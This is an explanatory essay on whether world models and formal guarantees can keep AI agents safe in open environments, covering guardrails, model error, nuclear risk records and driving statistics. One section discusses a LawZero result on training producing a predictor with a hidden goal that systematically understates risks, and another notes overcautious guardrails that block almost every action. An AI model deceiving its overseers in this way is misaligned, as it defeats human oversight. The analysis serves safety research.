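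Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 proposal was drafted and turned down co-authorship, replied to Ammann in a comment that it was "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and informative enough to be useful. Another reader asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. One suggestion was to assume that no message shorter than N bits can manipulate people, and to let the AI communicate only one bit per use. But an invoice agent with that limit couldn't write an email, and the person who made the suggestion admitted that nobody knows a good value for N.

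Ammann limits the approach to scientifically well-understood domains where chaotic dynamics don't dominate. She lists electrical grids and supply chains as good candidates. She doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out over a large group. The invoice agent falls outside these limits because it reads free text and deals with particular people.

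By May 2026 the aims of the British programme had shifted. In its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann still wants a modelling language that can express both probabilities and uncertainty without probabilities, but the first applications are now in cybersecurity. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world because AI has advanced faster than it expected. The change therefore isn't evidence against world models, but it leaves fewer chances to find out whether sound and useful models can be built for domains outside software.

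### Three ways a bound can fail

**A value can fall outside the range.** If the model assumes a friction of at least 0.3 and the road has 0.25, the car may not stop in time. Engineers can fix this by lowering the bound, but the car must then drive more slowly, as shown above. The lowered bound also protects against causes that nobody listed, as long as they act through friction. A model that allows for friction as low as 0.05 doesn't need to include diesel, wet leaves or worn tyres.

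**The model may leave out an influence entirely.** The braking model covers only stationary obstacles. Suppose a car designed for a friction of 0.05 is travelling at 6 m/s when an oncoming car drifts into its lane. The first car stops well within 40 m, but the other car still hits it. No bound on friction would have helped, because the other car's drift doesn't act through friction. Similarly, the invoice agent's makers could assume that their email filter misses 5% of leaks instead of 0.1%, but their model would still leave out the shared folder.

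**Deployment can change how the variables depend on each other.** Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on test mileage with the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around automated cars. The same change in behavior can invalidate a bound. Suppose engineers film ordinary traffic, find that drivers who change lanes leave at least 20 m to the car behind, and build a car that can handle a 20 m gap. Drivers learn that this car always gives way and start to cut in at 10 m. The engineers lower the bound to 10 m and make the car more cautious, and drivers respond by cutting in at 5 m. If drivers always take half the gap that the car is ready for, no bound above zero will hold.

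The bound keeps failing because the drivers' behaviour now depends on the car's design, and the model has no arrow from the design to the behaviour. Robert Lucas criticized economic policy models for the same kind of mistake. Engineers can add the arrow, but they then need to know how drivers will respond to a car that isn't yet on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues write in a footnote that designers should assume conditions will shift after deployment, since powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

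Widening the bounds on existing variables therefore fixes only the first kind of failure. Modellers must add a new variable to account for a missing influence, or a new dependence to account for a response to deployment, and they can do so only if they have thought of that influence or response.

### Listening to the most pessimistic theory

Engineers could also have a machine learn several theories of how the world might work instead of just one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail of this kind, which blocks an action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee goes by the average opinion, it may outvote the member who is right, but it can avoid underestimating the risk by going by whoever predicts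 the most harm.

A committee that listens to every crank would never do anything, so the guardrail also takes into account how plausible each theory is. It starts with a prior, which gives each theory a weight, and raises or lowers the weights according to how well each theory predicts the data. Suppose it ends up with these theories about tonight's road:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance that an emergency stop fails |
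|---|---|---|
| Dry | 60% | 0.1% |
| Wet | 39% | 0.2% |
| Frozen | 1% | 60% |

The weighted average is 0.74%. With a limit of 1%, a guardrail that uses the average lets the car drive, but one that uses the frozen theory's estimate keeps it in the garage.

Bengio and colleagues' main rule for choosing which theories to take seriously uses a number α between 0 and 1. The guardrail keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the more plausible ones. For the frozen theory this ratio is 0.01, so the guardrail keeps it if α is 0.01 or less. They prove that if

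α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays among those the guardrail keeps. The true risk is then never higher than the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. If the road really is frozen, the frozen theory had a prior weight of 10%, and one wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

The same formula shows that the result assumes the true theory has a prior weight above zero. If the weight is zero because nobody included the theory, α would have to be below zero, and the theorem guarantees nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the usual name for this assumption, realizability. Game theorists say that the prior contains a grain of truth.

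Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the weight moves to the theories that come closest to predicting the data. Those theories may be badly wrong about harm. If the committee has no frozen theory and all its data come from mild nights, the dry and wet theories can fit those data perfectly. On the first night of frost, the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is then 0.2%, when the true risk is 60%.

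Their experiment shows how much reward an agent can lose when its guardrail is too cautious. The agent repeatedly chooses among ten options to collect rewards, but the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a set level. There are 1,024 possible rules for how large the rewards are, all equally likely at the start. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves for each setting of the guardrail. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often set off an explosion. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

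Each rule has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end. The true rule was always among the 1,024, so the experiment tested how much caution reduces performance in that case, but not what happens when the true rule is missing. Bengio and colleagues list both overcaution and the lack of a true theory as open problems. They want a limit on overcaution, and they hope that partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, might remove the need for one theory that gets everything right.

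*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends this caution to the safety specification. In its design for a "Scientist AI", which makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals, the guardrail blocks an action if it is too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the specification. For the invoice agent, this would help with a vague term such as "customer data", because the guardrail would treat an order number as customer data if it was unclear whether it counted.

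A more recent argument for the Scientist AI comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely it is that training produces a predictor that does harm by systematically understating risks. They prove an upper limit of

C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score about equally well in training, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and the argument for a small C is that the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

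This result concerns hidden goals, and it measures danger by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the prior and the data, which may differ from what is true. A predictor that has never had evidence of black ice, and honestly reports that an icy road is safe, therefore doesn't count as dangerous. The paper presenting the result says that whether a perfect reasoner would recognise the relevant hazards is "not settled by our theorems". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

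The 2026 design does have a way to handle predictions that change what they predict. Suppose a traffic service announces a probability p of a jam on a bridge, and enough drivers stay away to make the real probability 0.9 − 0.8p. Announcing 90% would make the real probability 18%, but announcing 50% would make it 50%, so that announcement would be accurate. The predictor treats the announcement as an intervention and works out its effects. Separate code, which people can audit, then looks for an announcement that remains true once it is public. This supplies the causal arrow that the lane-changing model lacked. The predictor still has to learn how drivers respond, and there may be little data on that before the first announcement.

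### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to do without realizability. *Embedded Agency* and later work stress that an agent is part of the world it models, so it can't contain a complete model of that world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the theory, shows what can go wrong using a learner that assumes coin flips are independent and the coin has some fixed bias. After h heads in n flips, the learner estimates the probability of heads on the next flip as (h + 1)/(n + 2).

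If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at one half, which is wrong but tolerable. But the coin could instead give 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the 8 tails, the learner has seen 5 heads in 15 flips and puts the probability of tails at 65%. The next 16 flips are all heads. The learner then puts the probability of heads at 67%, and the next 32 flips are all tails. More data never helps, because every theory the learner considers has a fixed bias.

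An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, as in imprecise probability. It can include a definite claim about part of the world and leave the rest open, for example "friction is at least 0.3, and other drivers may do anything". The agent judges each action by its lowest expected value across the set, and picks the action with the highest such value.

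The introduction illustrates the difference with a bet. A predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks one of them. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with his own answers, so he expects to profit. But Omega can foresee his answers and asks a question he'll get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. She would lose money by betting in the worst case, so she declines.

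Attackers look for a question the invoice agent will get wrong, much as Omega does with Bob. Ingrid's approach suits that situation better than Bob's, but it works for her because she loses nothing by declining. An agent can usually leave an invoice unpaid for a day, but a car on a motorway has no equally safe way of doing nothing.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind. An environment can respond to how an agent is disposed to act as well as to its actions, and the paper gives the example of automated cars whose driving style human drivers anticipate. The agent had a better worst case than ordinary learning agents in a small choice problem where some of the uncertainty had no probabilities assigned to it. It also chose well in Newcomb's problem,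 in which a predictor decides how much money to put in a box by forecasting what the agent will do. Both problems have only a few possible outcomes, and nothing carries over from one round to the next, so they are much simpler than traffic.

The theory considerably weakens the assumption of realizability. The agent no longer needs a hypothesis that describes the world exactly, but it still needs one whose set is wide enough to include the world. The hypothesis "friction is at least 0.3, and other drivers may do anything" is false on ice, where friction is lower. The agent's designers can avoid such mistakes by assuming less, but this makes the agent less useful, as it did when the engineers lowered the friction bound.

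### Two general defences

Ammann repeats Dalrymple and colleagues' point that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and adds that their method doesn't obviously need more assumptions, or more doubtful ones, than others do.

Whether such a model avoids the problem depends mainly on what its users claim. The invoice agent's makers can claim that it leaked nothing in ten thousand test runs if they assume only that they would have noticed a leak. They can claim that it will leak less than once in a thousand tasks next year if they assume that those tasks will resemble the tests. Claiming that no customer data will ever leave the company requires them to assume that they know every route by which it could. The defence is a fair answer to a rival who makes an equally strong claim by other means, but it has no force against someone who claims less.

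Dalrymple and colleagues go further, saying that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does. This seems right, but in an open environment it may just mean that some specifications are impossible to guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues' other defence is that a dangerous AI implies a world people can model. This works only if finding one harmful path takes about as much knowledge as excluding all of them, and it can take much less. Suppose there are 100 routes by which data could leave a company, each with a 5% chance of being open, independently of the others. An attacker who knows how to try only 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding an open one (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). A defender who knows the other 80, four times as many, and has closed every one still faces the same 64% chance that at least one of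 the remaining 20 is open.

A mathematical result about computer programs points in the same direction. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide which programs an agent may run, where a program's behaviour determines whether it is dangerous. No finite blacklist can block all the dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many. And no algorithm can block every dangerous program while letting every harmless one through. An attacker needs only one program that gets past. The theorem still allows a guardrail that blocks all the dangerous programs and some harmless ones too, as an over-approximation does.

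The knowledge might also be in a form that experts can't audit. An AI could predict people well enough to manipulate them even if no one could turn its predictions into an explicit model. Its developers could ask it to search for harmful paths, and it would probably find many that they had missed, but failing to find more wouldn't prove that none were left.

In some cases, though, the defender needs less knowledge than the attacker. Responding to the worry about dangerous DNA, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, said that nobody has to predict what every sequence would do. A biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and a gatekeeper in front of the synthesis machine would refuse everything else. An attacker has to know which sequences are deadly, while the gatekeeper only has to check each request against the list. This works because everything the machine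 makes has to pass the gatekeeper, provided that nobody tampers with it and no unguarded machine exists elsewhere. The invoice agent has no single point that all of its data has to pass, since it has an email account, a web browser, a command line and a set of shared folders.

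## How small a risk can a model support if the model itself may be wrong?

A verifier might prove that, according to its world model, an AI system has at most a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster in its first year. That figure can include uncertainty expressed inside the model, such as how often roads freeze, but not the chance that the model's structure is wrong. Anyone who relies on the figure has to add that chance separately.

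### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Either the model is right and harm happens anyway, or the model is wrong and harm happens. These two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

"Right" means accurate enough for the purpose. The proof supplies only the first factor, P(harm | model right). Suppose that this is 10⁻⁹, that the model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and that there is a 1% chance of harm if it is. Then

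P(harm) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is one in 100,000, ten thousand times the proved figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A tighter proof wouldn't help, since the total would still be 10⁻⁵ even if the proved risk were zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. For anyone deciding whether to switch the collider on, 10⁻⁴⁰ is no more reassuring than 10⁻²⁰, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger than either.

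Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate how often careful arguments are wrong. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors are probably more common, since journals don't retract every flawed paper. One in a thousand is therefore an optimistic figure for P(model wrong).

An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 99.99%, the model is adequate with probability 99% if the theory is, and the calculation is correct with probability 95%. The argument is then sound with probability 94%. A computer-checked proof makes the calculation almost certain and raises the total to 99%, but more proving can't remove the remaining 1% risk, which lies in the theory and the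 model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because their model neglected the reactions of one kind of lithium in the bomb.

P(harm | model wrong) is harder to estimate. Physicists had put the risk that a collider in New York State would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 10⁻¹² per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and in physics this may be the usual case. The conclusion is less likely to hold when someone is searching for the flaw. A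 braking model that omits ice leads to harm only if the car has to stop on ice, but attackers will look for whatever the invoice agent's model omits.

Doubt about an argument is likely to raise a risk estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, doubt could just as well lower the estimate. In their main example, allowing for a flawed argument raises a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶. They concede that their own argument might be wrong, but even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should put the risk at about 10⁻⁷.

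They recommend a second, independent argument. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. But two verifiers that use the same world model aren't independent, because both lack whatever the model leaves out.

### A chance of error at every step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to build model error into a guarantee. Suppose a safety specification covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If a system provably meets the specification in the model, it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

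(1 − ε)ⁿ

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and at all of the first n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The system is safe as long as the model is right, so the probability that it stays safe for n steps is also at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is cautious in one respect, because it counts every model error as a disaster.

If ε is one in a million, the bound is 99% over ten thousand steps but only 37% over a million. A car that chooses an action ten times a second takes ten thousand steps in 17 minutes and a million in 28 hours. For the bound to be 99% over a year of driving an hour a day, ε would have to be below one in 1.3 billion.

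The multiplication is valid only if the chance of error at each step stays below ε, given that the model has been right so far. This condition suits brief, random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, but not a missing variable. Leaving ice out of a braking model makes no difference in summer but makes its predictions wrong throughout the first frosty night. If there is a one in a thousand chance that such an omission matters on a given trip, the bound can't exceed 99.9%, however small the chance of other errors.

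In an open environment, it is hard to see where a value for ε could come from. The most obvious source is the model's own record. If its predictions have been right in N independent steps, we can be 95% confident that ε is below about 3/N, so a bound of one in a million requires three million independent steps without an error. The car completes three million steps in 83 hours, but steps on the same trip aren't independent, and 83 hours of driving in July provide almost no evidence about how well the model predicts in frost.

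Experts could also estimate ε. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes two ways out of "model-land", the imaginary world in which a model is perfect. Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with results every day, but people predicting the climate in 2100 can't, so they have to rely on expert judgement about how the model relates to reality. The UN's climate panel used such judgement for global temperature. Its models gave a range with a stated probability of 90%, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two in three chance of falling within it, which raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10% to about 33%.

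This sort of correction is honest and useful, but it changes probabilities by tens of percentage points. A rare disaster caused by a new kind of AI system resembles the climate case, since nobody can watch it happen a few hundred times first. Experts may be able to tell a 1% chance of model error from a 30% chance, but they have no experience of telling a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

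### Predicted and actual nuclear accidents

A third possibility is to look at how well similar models have performed. Nuclear engineers have the longest record, because they have published calculated accident rates since the 1970s. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine these estimates.

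As Raju (2014) recounts in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, General Electric in 1966 put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year, because three subsystems would all have to fail and each would do so only once in a hundred years. This calculation assumes the failures are independent. In 2011, a tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve in the same year would be about 10⁻¹¹.

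By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight reactors that had suffered core damage, three of them at Fukushima, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. The French company Areva had calculated a rate of one per 1.4 million reactor-years for its new EPR design. At that rate, the industry would have had about 0.01 accidents in its entire history.

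Raju then calculated the probability that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure. He initially treated all rates as equally likely, assumed that accidents happen independently at a constant rate, and updated on the eight accidents. The probability was 5 × 10⁻²⁴. It rose to 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ when he allowed safety to have improved by up to a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors.

Those figures need the same caution as the industry's. None of the eight accidents happened in an EPR. Even if safety had improved by the full factor of 50, eight accidents in total would imply a rate today of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly sixty times Areva's figure. Raju's calculation therefore gives almost no chance that the EPR is a thousand times safer than early reactors. That claim may well be wrong, but the chance that it is right is surely greater than 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Raju also warns against taking his exact numbers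 literally.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) responds to such comparisons on behalf of the US nuclear regulator. It objects that pooling all accidents treats reactors as interchangeable, although designs, sites and rules differ and plants have changed a great deal since the 1970s. Predictions for operating American plants average about one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years. The worldwide accident rate is roughly ten times higher, a much smaller gap than for the EPR. The United States has had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the average predicted rate, the chance of at least one in that time was 17%, so the American record doesn't contradict the predictions.

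This is a good reply, but if reactors differ too much for anyone to pool their accidents, no accident record can confirm the predictions either. Siu and colleagues also acknowledge that the published uncertainty ranges typically leave out doubts about the models themselves, and that analysts don't usually quantify "unknown unknowns". In the formula above, a predicted accident rate is P(harm | model right).

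Near misses provide more data. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, studied events in which some safeguards failed and further failures would have damaged the core. To estimate the rate of core damage, they added up each event's estimated probability of ending in core damage and divided the total by the years of operation. They defend pooling the data because most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar hazards. By their estimate, the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and is now below 10⁻⁴, perhaps as low as 10⁻⁵, in line with the predictions. But the method isn't independent of those predictions, because the probabilities for the American events come from the same kind of risk model.

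Wheatley and colleagues also report that the regulator's models had failed to capture 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010. Such gaps may not matter much at the rates predicted for existing plants. Suppose a plant's true accident rate is 10 × 10⁻⁵, of which 7 × 10⁻⁵ comes from sequences in the model and 3 × 10⁻⁵ from sequences nobody listed. The prediction is then too low by a factor of only 1.4. Now suppose engineers design a new plant in which every listed sequence is a hundred times rarer. The predicted rate falls to 7 × 10⁻⁷, but the true rate is still about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than forty times as high. As engineers get better at removing the dangers in their model, a larger share of the remaining risk lies outside it.

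Much of that risk may come from outside the plant. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* attributes 95% of it to exogenous factors. In Cartwright's terms, a reactor is a well-built machine that is imperfectly shielded from outside influences.

Predictions also depend on who makes them. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng et al., 2026) compares predictions for eleven Japanese reactors with those for American reactors of the same generation and broadly similar design. It covers only accidents that start inside the plant, excluding flooding. The Japanese predictions averaged one core-damage accident per 400,000 reactor-years, and the American ones averaged one per 42,000. Safety equipment that Japan added after Fukushima explains only part of the difference. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that the low figures reflect the analysts' data,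 assumptions and modelling choices, and shouldn't be read as direct measures of safety. If predictions for such similar reactors can differ about tenfold, a calculated rate of 10⁻⁷ doesn't show that a reactor is safer than one with a calculated rate of 10⁻⁶.

### Small errors that grow

The nuclear models went wrong mainly by leaving things out. A model can also include everything that matters and still give useless probabilities, if one of its equations is slightly wrong. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate this with fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's value will be

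4r(1 − r)

The true law mixes in a little of another curve:

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

The two formulas' predictions for one week ahead never differ by more than 0.005. If the pond starts 30% full, the forecaster's formula gives 2.2% after four weeks and the true law gives 2.5%. After ten weeks, the forecaster's formula gives 4% and the true law gives 35%.

If the forecaster doesn't know exactly how many fish there are at the start, the usual solution is to run the model from many possible starting values and report the spread of results. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 values. Under the true law, the spread remained a good guide to what happened. The slightly wrong formula gave a similar spread for four weeks, but by the eighth week the two spreads hardly overlapped. The forecaster was then giving high probabilities to things that didn't happen and low ones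 to what did. They call this the hawkmoth effect, as distinct from the better-known butterfly effect, which concerns small errors in the starting values.

Thompson and Smith doubt that forecasters can solve the problem by running several different models. Forecasters can cover a range of starting values fairly well, but there are infinitely many ways to write the equations, and nobody knows how to sample them fairly.

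Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, object to using the example of an invented pond as a general argument against a wide range of models, including some in climate science. They say the example can't show how often real systems behave the same way. Critics add that weather forecasts face no such threat, and meteorologists do make good probability forecasts with equations they know are imperfect. *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* argues that these criticisms fail and that structural errors can limit forecasts in principle.

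For safety cases, the most important factor is how long errors have to build up. An emergency stop lasts a few seconds, so a small error stays small. If the coefficient of friction on a wet road is 0.38 instead of 0.40, a car at 15 m/s needs 1.5 m more to stop. The invoice agent may work for hours, and each message it sends affects what other people do next, so a small early error can lead to a quite different situation. Meteorologists know how many days ahead they can trust their forecasts because they have checked thousands of them. A safety case that relies on long simulations needs a similar record of checked predictions.

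The pond example also shows a problem with the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ. The forecaster's formula is slightly wrong almost every week, so on a strict reading ε is close to 1 and the bound is too close to 0 to be useful. If the formula counts as wrong only when it is off by more than 0.005, which never happens, then ε is 0 and the bound is 1, but the forecast still fails. A sound version of the model would have to allow for an error of up to 0.005 every week, and its predicted range would soon include almost any number of fish.

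### Counting kilometres

Someone who distrusts the model can try to show safety from driving data alone. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its cars drive at least 3.85 million km, on average, between serious collisions. If collisions happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of driving d km without one is e^(−d/M), where M is the average distance between them. For M = 3.85 million km, this chance falls to 5% at d = 11.5 million km. If the cars have driven that far without a serious collision, the manufacturer can therefore claim an average of at least 3.85 million km with 95% confidence. If they have had one, the same claim requires about 18.3 million km of driving.

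*Driving to safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". The amount of test driving required grows as the accident becomes rarer. The study contrasted whole vehicles with parts such as airbags, which manufacturers can test in a laboratory because they can define and recreate the conditions in which the parts must work.

Developers can now drive much further than seemed realistic then. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo had covered about 100 million miles (161 million km) with passengers and no human driver, with far fewer injuries and serious crashes than human drivers. If some type of accident had never happened in that distance, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 54 million km. That is strong evidence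 about fairly rare accidents, but showing with the same confidence that a risk is below one in a billion per hour would take three billion hours without an accident. At 40 km/h, cars would cover about 750 times Waymo's distance in that time.

The method needs no account of friction or pedestrians, but it does need these assumptions:

- Each kilometre carries the same risk, and one collision doesn't make another more likely.
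- Future trips have the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as past ones.
- Other people continue to behave as they did during the test.
- The car and its software don't change.
- Somebody notices and records every collision.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, agrees that such assumptions of invariance are normally wrong. It argues that the calculation is still useful because it shows the most a manufacturer could claim under the best possible conditions, and some manufacturers claim more.

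### Conservative Bayesian inference

The same contributor points out that manufacturers take precautions when they build a car, so assessors have some confidence in it before it drives its first kilometre. Conservative Bayesian inference estimates how much the driving adds to that confidence by combining the safety case with the car's record on the road. Assessors state only the one or two probabilities they can defend, rather than one for every possible accident rate as in ordinary Bayesian inference, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

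Suppose the engineers aimed for one collision per 38.5 million km, ten times better than the required 3.85 million. From their evidence, an assessor is confident to degree p that they achieved this. The worst case that fits this statement is that the car only just meets the engineers' goal, with probability p, and otherwise only just misses the requirement. A much worse car would probably have had a collision by now, so a clean record would count strongly against that possibility. It counts least against a car that barely misses the requirement. If a is the collision rate the engineers aimed for and b the highest rate the requirement allows, then after d km without a collision the confidence that the car meets the requirement is at least

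p·e^(−ad) / (p·e^(−ad) + (1 − p)·e^(−bd))

| Confidence before driving | Collision-free distance for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 million km | 10.3 million km |
| 50% | 12.6 million km | 19.7 million km |
| 10% | 22.0 million km | 29.1 million km |

With a good safety case, the car needs less than a third of the 11.5 million km that the purely statistical method requires, but with a weak one it needs more than that method does. This is because the 95% means different things in the two methods. In the statistical method, it means that a car that fails the requirement would rarely produce such a clean record. In the method that uses the safety case, it is the probability that the car meets the requirement, which must account for any earlier reasons for doubt.

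The same approach helps with the hardest term in Ord and colleagues' formula, P(harm | model wrong). Suppose a system has run for T hours without an accident. If its model is wrong, the true accident rate λ could be anything, but a high rate would probably have shown itself already. The chance that the model is wrong, that the system has still survived T hours, and that it has an accident in the next hour is about

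P(model wrong) × λ × e^(−λT)

The risk from model error is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals P(model wrong)/(2.72 × T). With a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong and 10,000 hours without an accident, this risk is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Reducing it to one in a billion per hour takes about 370,000 accident-free hours, which a hundred cars driving nonstop could complete in five months. A model that is probably right and a long accident-free record can therefore together support a much smaller risk than either could alone.

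*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) proposes expanding the use of a new system in stages, with each stage justified by the safe operation before it. Longer stages raise the worst-case risk. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong and the next stage is as long as all operation so far, the chance that model error causes an accident during that stage is at most about 0.25%. If the next stage is ten times as long as all operation so far, the limit is about 0.7%.

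This argument still requires the future to resemble the past, and someone has to justify the figure for P(model wrong). If the company gives its model of the invoice agent a 10% chance of being wrong, then after ten thousand tasks without a leak, the risk from model error on the next task is at most about four in a million. That bound holds as long as the tasks keep coming from the same mix and the agent stays the same. If an attacker learns about the shared folder, or the developer updates the language model, the leak rate can change suddenly, and the ten thousand clean tasks no longer limit it.

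## How do causal and learned world models fare outside the setting they were built for?

A safety case for an open environment needs a model that stays accurate when the tasks, the software or the attackers change. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that an agent can adapt to a wide range of changes only if it has learned roughly what causes what. But on real data, predictors that use only causal features have usually done worse in new settings than those that use every available feature.

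### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt study an agent that must make a decision after somebody has changed its environment. The agent knows what changed but can't practise in the changed environment. Its regret is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible average. They prove that if an agent has no regret for all changes of a certain kind, an observer can use its choices to work out the full causal model of everything that affects its reward. If the regret is small, the observer gets an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret.

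These changes are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that does not depend on other variables, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

The proof uses the mixture at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose an automated van decides each night whether to go out. A trip earns 1 point on a road without ice and loses 9 points on an icy one, while staying in earns nothing. An observer wants to find p, the probability of ice when there is frost, but can only watch the van's choices. The observer tells the van that with probability q somebody will bring about frost and leave the road alone, and that otherwise somebody will bring about frost and clear the road of ice. A trip then earns on average

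q × (1 − 10p) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 10pq

The best policy is to go out until q reaches 1/(10p), so if the van stops going out at q = 1/3, p must be 0.3. A similar mixture gives the probability of ice without frost, and if this differs from p, frost affects ice. A van with a regret of up to 0.1 points could switch anywhere between q = 0.30 and q = 0.37, so the observer would learn only that p is between 0.27 and 0.33. With enough regret, the observer could not detect weak causal links.

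Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good approximate causal model can keep its regret low. Under these changes, adapting well and knowing the causal model therefore amount to the same thing. But the theorem has limits that matter for safety:

- **The set of variables is fixed.** Some variables may be hidden from the agent, but no new kind of object can turn up.
- **Each change leaves the other mechanisms alone.** Bringing about frost must not alter how other drivers behave, unless the model already has an arrow for that.
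- **The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment.** This is true of labelling a photograph but not of driving or sending emails. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such cases.
- **The agent must cope with every such change to every relevant variable.** An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned less.

Cartwright could accept all of this, since the theorem assumes the modularity she doubts. The theorem also doesn't imply that any agent is robust. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal structure, an agent can't learn it and so can't adapt to all the changes.

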